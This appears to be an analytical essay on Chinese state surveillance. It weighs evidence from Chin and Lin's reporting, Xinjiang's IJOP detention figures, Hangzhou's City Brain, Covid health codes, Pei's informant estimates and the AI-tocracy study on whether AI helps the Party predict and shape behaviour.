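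State media joined in the complaints, which the Party could have censored, and attacked the companies. Chin described this to Democracy Paradox as "political jiu-jitsu", because it put the Party on the public's side and framed privacy as a problem with companies. But state media hardly mentioned the government's own failure in 2022, when someone offered for sale the personal data of about a billion people, taken from an unsecured Shanghai police database.

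In 2021 China passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which Chin called probably the strictest in the world after Europe's. Lin told Kuo that it stops estate agents, for instance, from scanning the faces of people who walk into a showroom to decide how to sell to them. It also makes government agencies answerable for data leaks. But state security agencies can still collect whatever they say they need without disclosing what they take. The book quotes the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, who concluded that the law leaves the government's access to data unchanged.

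Lin thinks the Party was being practical, since even a government without elections has to avoid riots. Kuo, crediting the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer, suggested that the Party may have wanted to make data secure because companies can't trade it in a proper market otherwise. Either motive would explain the rules for companies. Chin compared the reasoning behind the exemption for state security to that behind the Patriot Act, which the United States passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the argument that security had to come before privacy.

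The strategy became harder to sustain in 2022, when cities used the same tools to keep people in their homes during Covid lockdowns. By late 2023 the government had published draft rules to restrict facial recognition. Chin told Byler that the rules would not bind the government, but he took them as a sign of how suspicious the public had become.

### How far the contrast holds

American and other foreign companies helped build the Chinese system. Sun Microsystems, Cisco, Canada's Nortel and Germany's Siemens all attended early police technology fairs in China around 2000, and Sun sold the police their first national fingerprint database. Lin went through hundreds of government contracts and found police requesting Seagate and Western Digital hard drives and Intel and Nvidia chips by name. About half of 37 Chinese companies that an industry association had praised for their "Safe Cities"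 work had supply or financial ties to American and other foreign companies. Fidelity, Qualcomm and Silver Lake invested in SenseTime. When the US government later restricted sales to SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary, the company said its other subsidiaries could still buy American chips.

American companies' willingness to profit from Chinese surveillance doesn't make their purpose the same as the Party's. Most of this business isn't surveillance capitalism in Zuboff's sense either, because a company that sells a hard drive to the police doesn't get the data on it.

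American police use of company data is a more serious problem for the contrast. Chin pointed out to Kuo that police in states that ban abortion can ask Google who has searched for abortions, or buy data from data brokers on who has visited a clinic. Police who can buy the data may not need a judge's approval, which Lin presents as the American safeguard. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues that both democratic and illiberal governments now depend on companies for data about whole populations. Her greatest fear is that state and corporate surveillance will merge.

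Chin accepts much of this, but says China's surveillance still differs in its scale, its ambition and how little restrains it. The cameras and the central database show the scale, and the police warrants and the 2021 law show the lack of restraint. But scale and lack of restraint don't establish what the Party ultimately wants, since an American police department that didn't have to worry about judges or reporters might collect just as much data simply to catch more criminals.

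Chin told Selinger that two years earlier he would have ruled out the United States becoming more like China, but he now thought some form of "techno-authoritarianism" was possible there if courts and independent media weakened.

Chin also thinks that democracies have no clear vision of how to use these technologies, while China has a simple one, that they make life safer and easier and governments should use them as they like. He told Barboza that Americans tend to dismiss state surveillance as all bad without weighing its harms and benefits. Zuboff also says that democracies have failed to offer an alternative, but she goes well beyond the debate Chin asks for and wants to abolish the trade in behavioural data.

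Chin's criticism now fits Europe less well. In 2022 he described the European Union as still considering a ban on real-time surveillance. The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024, and since February 2025 the Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places and the prediction of crimes solely from a person's profile. Police may still use live facial recognition for purposes such as searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. When Chin spoke to Democracy Paradox in 2023, the United States had no general privacy law, and states and cities were taking different approaches to facial recognition.

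Chinese companies had sold surveillance systems to at least 80 countries by 2020, according to a count by the political scientist Sheena Greitens. Chin doubts that Beijing expects those countries to copy its whole system, which few could afford or staff. He thinks Beijing mainly wants the world to accept that governments may use such technology however they see fit.

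## Whether the systems predict and shape behaviour

Before Uganda's police bought a $126 million surveillance system from Huawei in 2019, the Chinese ambassador flew a group of them to Beijing to see how the Ministry of Public Security uses such equipment, according to China Leadership Monitor. A visit like this can show that a camera recognises a face, but not whether the system helps police foresee trouble or changes how people behave. Evidence on either point is scarce even within China, and Chin and Lin rely mainly on two cases, Xinjiang and Hangzhou.

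### Sorting people in Xinjiang

Uyghurs in Xinjiang had to scan an ID card to enter or leave their housing compound, and gates at banks and shops compared the card with the holder's face. Police on the street could demand someone's phone and plug it into a scanner. Chin told Democracy Paradox that the scanner looked for anything from terrorist material, which was extremely rare, to software for evading censorship and photos of Turkish film stars. Every Uyghur also had to fill in a paper form that asked how often and where they prayed and whom they knew abroad. The poet Tahir Hamut, whose story opens and closes the book, brought a copy when he escaped to the United States.

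These records went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which a state-owned defence contractor built on technology meant to help the Chinese army track enemy fighters. The platform combines records from many sources into one searchable profile, a technique called data fusion that does not require AI. If a man buys petrol unusually often, has a Koran on his phone and lists a cousin in Turkey on his form, an official can see all three facts together. Some of the records come from cameras and microphones that use AI to recognise faces and voices. Chin said the platform itself did not necessarily use AI, and that people as well as software decided who went to the camps. He told CBS News that how the platform rated people "safe", "average" or "unsafe" was "a bit of a black box".

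Guards at the checkpoints could detain anyone the system rated unsafe. A leaked bulletin, translated in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training", the government's name for the camps, and criminally detained 706. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Officials therefore detained about two thirds of the people flagged, but only 3 per cent as criminal suspects.

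Human Rights Watch studied a list of detainees from Aksu prefecture. According to the Jakarta Post's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020), the group concluded that the platform had flagged the "vast majority" for legal behaviour, such as phoning relatives abroad or repeatedly switching off a phone. The authorities had detained only about 10 per cent for terrorism or extremism.

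This monitoring is extensive, but it is doubtful that it predicts behaviour. Nobody outside the government has compared the ratings with what people went on to do, and many of the criteria describe a way of life that officials disliked. "Unsafe" may have been more a label for people who lived that way than a forecast of what they would do. The camps certainly tried to shape behaviour, but they did it with guards and classrooms, while software helped choose whom to send there. Detainees who failed to satisfy the staff were made to squat, denied food or, in some cases, beaten.

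### Why rare threats are hard to predict

When real threats are rare, even a very accurate test can flag mostly people who are not threats. In an invented example, a region of 10 million people contains 1,000 real threats. A test that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. Someone it flags would have roughly a one in a hundred chance of being a threat.

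Catching the last ten threats would barely change this. The test would have to wrongly flag only one harmless person in 10,000 to bring the false flags down to about the number of correct ones. No plausible list of habits is that accurate, because many harmless people also buy petrol and phone their relatives.

Officials with 101,000 names could investigate them all, which would take an enormous number of detectives, or intern them all. Internment removes the 990 along with the 100,000, and a government that cares little about wrongful detention might consider that a success. The host of Democracy Paradox suggested to Chin that the camps were evidence of the technology's limits, because a state that really knew who was dangerous could have been more selective. Chin agreed that there were definite limits. But he and Lin also argue that the Party wanted to change the culture of a whole people,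 in which case it may have wanted to detain large numbers from the start. The bulletin's figures are consistent with either explanation.

### Vendors and traffic in Hangzhou

City Eye flagged 19,000 potential violations, compared with the foot patrols' 2,600, which is good evidence of monitoring. The cameras work around the clock, and the local commander said he kept staff to watch the screens only because he would have felt bad about firing them. The figures don't show how many of the 19,000 were real violations, or whether the vendors stayed away afterwards. If City Eye were changing the vendors' behaviour, the count should eventually fall.

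Alibaba's City Brain comes closer to both predicting and shaping behaviour. It combines video from road junctions with cars' GPS data, estimates where traffic will be heavy, and keeps lights green for longer on those roads. Lin told CBS News that Hangzhou fell from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th within a couple of years. When a woman on the outskirts fell into a river, the system turned the lights green for her ambulance and halved its journey time.

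The drop in the ranking is impressive, but City Brain may not be the only cause. Lin partly blamed the old jams on an immature subway, so a better subway would also have helped, and a ranking depends on what happens in other cities too. Still, it is entirely plausible that the system works, because traffic is much easier to predict than dissent. Rush hour comes every weekday, so the software can compare its forecasts with the result hundreds of times a year. A mistake delays drivers by a few minutes, and they have little reason to hide where they are going. None of this is true of people planning a protest, so success with traffic is little evidence that the Party could predict one.

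### Separate databases and social credit

Lin described the system as all-seeing "in a retrospective sense", which fits most of what she and Chin saw. But even retracing a suspect's steps can be difficult, because state security agents don't always want to share camera footage with the ordinary police. Engineers call isolated databases "data islands", and Chin and Lin told Tiezzi that China was "one huge archipelago" of them. They thought officials in Hangzhou and a few similar cities had come fairly close to a single view of their data.

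Social credit is even more fragmented. It consists mostly of court blacklists of people who have not paid their debts or obeyed a judgment. Someone on a list may be unable to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, and people who phone them may hear a recorded message saying that they are calling an untrustworthy person. Chin told The China Project that social credit hardly uses AI and is not a single system. He also said that there is no single score and that people's friends are not evaluated, although many people abroad believe that every citizen has a score that falls if they play too many video games or have the wrong friends.

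A blacklist of this kind is clearly meant to shape behaviour, but it does not predict it. It penalises people for something they did, which gives them a reason to pay. An ordinary court could run it with a list of names and the cooperation of the railways.

### Control by reputation

Some of the most impressive stories about Chinese surveillance are false. State media reported that facial recognition in a Hangzhou housing compound was helping to find missing children and old people with dementia. Lin spent a day there asking residents whether they knew a family it had helped. She saw a promotional video in the management office in which the system found a lost child, and the woman at the counter told her that she had appeared in the video and that the people in it were acting.

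Chin and Lin call this Potemkin AI, the technology scholar Jathan Sadowski's term for technology presented as much more capable than it is. They compare its effect to the panopticon's, a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in the eighteenth century. A guard sits in a central tower, and the prisoners can't see whether he is watching them, so they have to behave as if he always is.

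Suppose a street vendor earns 50 yuan in an evening and the fine for unlicensed trading is 200 yuan. If she cares only about the money, she will stay at home once she believes the chance of a fine is more than one in four, whatever the real chance is. The city can therefore change her behaviour by advertising its cameras, even if it cannot predict anything about her.

Bluffing about surveillance should work less well for minor offences that people commit often, because a vendor who trades illegally for thirty evenings without a fine will probably lower her estimate of the chance of being caught. It should work better where the penalty is detention in a camp, because few people will risk testing the bluff. A reputation for seeing everything also makes prediction harder. People who think the state reads their messages will stop writing what they think, and the Party will learn less about what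 they want.

There is little evidence that such stories change how ordinary people behave. Chin said he felt "this immense weight" lift when he landed in Tokyo after China expelled him, but he was a foreign reporter whom the authorities had good reason to watch. He also told Barboza that most people he and Lin met outside Xinjiang, at least early in their research, did not notice the surveillance or think about it. If so, they can't have been changing their behaviour because of it.

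### Covid as a test

The pandemic gave the state an unusually good opportunity to show what it could do. In early 2020, cities closed all but one entrance to many housing compounds, a method police had used in Xinjiang. Cities then introduced smartphone health codes, which used people's recent movements to estimate whether they might have caught the virus. These predictions covered almost the whole population, and a code of the wrong colour could lead to detention.

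For a time the results looked excellent. By November 2020, when Xi proposed to the G20 that other countries adopt digital health certificates, China had reported fewer than 87,000 cases and just over 4,600 deaths. The United States had nearly 12 million cases and about 250,000 deaths. China had also locked down cities and closed its borders, so these figures don't measure how much the codes contributed. Chin and Lin found that nearly everyone they talked to was content to give up some privacy for a fairly normal life.

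The Omicron variant spread too fast for the system to trace. Officials switched from finding infected people to confining everyone. In Shanghai, one of the richest cities in China, residents ran short of food. Some places used drones to check that people stayed in, or fitted doors with buzzers that alerted the authorities if residents opened them too wide. In October 2022 a man hung a banner from Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling for Xi's removal, and many people who shared photos of it permanently lost access to WeChat's social functions.

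In November a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Many people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the residents and delayed the fire engines. Candlelight vigils grew into protests in several cities. Chin called the protests the biggest public defiance of the Party since 1989. The authorities either did not foresee them or could not prevent them. Afterwards, police used the Covid tracking tools to find people who had taken part.

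The following March, Chin judged that the technology works better as a stick than as a carrot, and these events fit that judgement well. The state could keep millions of people indoors and identify protesters after the fact. It could not trace a fast-moving virus, even with location data on almost every adult and frequent tests to correct its estimates. It also could not make people keep accepting the policy.

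### Evidence from contracts and yearbooks

Chin and Lin's evidence comes mostly from places they visited and people they interviewed. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, covers far more of the country. It draws on some 76,000 notices in which government offices sought surveillance equipment and services between 2004 and May 2020. According to ChinaFile's summary of the study, *Key Takeaways*, the yearly number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment.

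According to the notices, one town planned to put facial-recognition cameras where residents shop for groceries, catch the bus or see a doctor, and other places wanted software to forecast which citizens might cause trouble. Several documents contain the same passage about people who can now "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally", so some officials were probably copying from a common source. The notices are good evidence that the wish to predict behaviour had spread well beyond Beijing, but not that any predictions came true, because a procurement notice describes what an office wants before it has it. ChinaFile could not do first-hand reporting in China to see the systems in use, and it found no single database holding all the country's surveillance data.

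The political scientist Minxin Pei doubts that technology is the most important part of the system. He spent six years collecting data for *The Sentinel State* (2024), much of it from yearbooks, which most of China's nearly 3,000 counties publish and which sometimes disclose sensitive figures. He estimated in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that between 0.7 and 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, act as informants, mostly without pay. The estimate excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit. Two blacklists of people to watch contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million names.

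Pei's argument rests partly on the limits of cameras and phones. When he wrapped his own phone in aluminium foil and rang it, the call didn't get through. Before the national legislature meets each March, the authorities send police and local officials to knock on doors and check that people on the blacklists are at home. "You cannot send a robot to do the job", he told Democracy Paradox. The visits are also meant to deter the targets by showing them that the state is watching. Sometimes five people watch one target. Pei thinks the system works fairly well because it has few targets, but that it could be overwhelmed if a long slump drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest.

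The blacklists are a crude form of prediction that requires no AI. Officials blacklist repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups because they expect such people to cause trouble. But Pei's sources favour his conclusion. County yearbooks are more likely to include the number of informants in a district than details of how its software works, and Pei says that outsiders know very little about the software. ChinaFile's sources have the opposite bias, because procurement notices don't record unpaid neighbours who inform.

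Economists have come closest to measuring an effect. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They found that police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Departments that bought the technology also hired fewer police a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that AI replaces some of the labour that Pei considers essential.

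It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevented unrest, because prefectures with more unrest buy more AI in the first place. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Protests are likelier in some conditions than in others, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and police don't control thunderstorms. In standardised units, the estimated effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest was about

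0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is the amount of facial-recognition AI that local security agencies had already bought, measured in standard deviations from the average. A prefecture one standard deviation above the average thus had about a quarter less unrest from the same weather. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments.

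This is the best evidence that the technology helps the Party, but it isn't conclusive. The purchases aren't random, even if the weather is, and a police force that buys a lot of AI may also be doing other things to stop protests. Two of the four versions of the main estimate aren't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The study also doesn't show that anyone predicted a protest. Facial recognition could reduce unrest simply because people expect the police to identify them afterwards. The economists say they don't think China's political stability depends primarily on AI.

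### Language models

All this evidence predates the widespread use of large language models, which can read and sort text that older systems could only store or search for keywords. Chinese officials have begun to use them. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees", built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, for office work such as checking documents and passing residents' requests to the right department. In March TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive writing, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Nobody had established who built it. Sorting text this way would make monitoring cheaper and could bring complaints to officials' attention sooner, but it doesn't forecast what people will do.

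A case that OpenAI described in October 2025 is closer to prediction. The company had banned a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. There is no public evidence that anyone built it or that it worked.

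Language models could in principle reduce false alarms by checking every flagged person's file a second time. In the invented region of 10 million, a second test as accurate as the first would cut the 101,000 flags to about 980 real threats and 1,000 harmless people. But this works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. A model that reads the same file, with the same petrol purchases and calls to relatives abroad, is likely to flag the same people.
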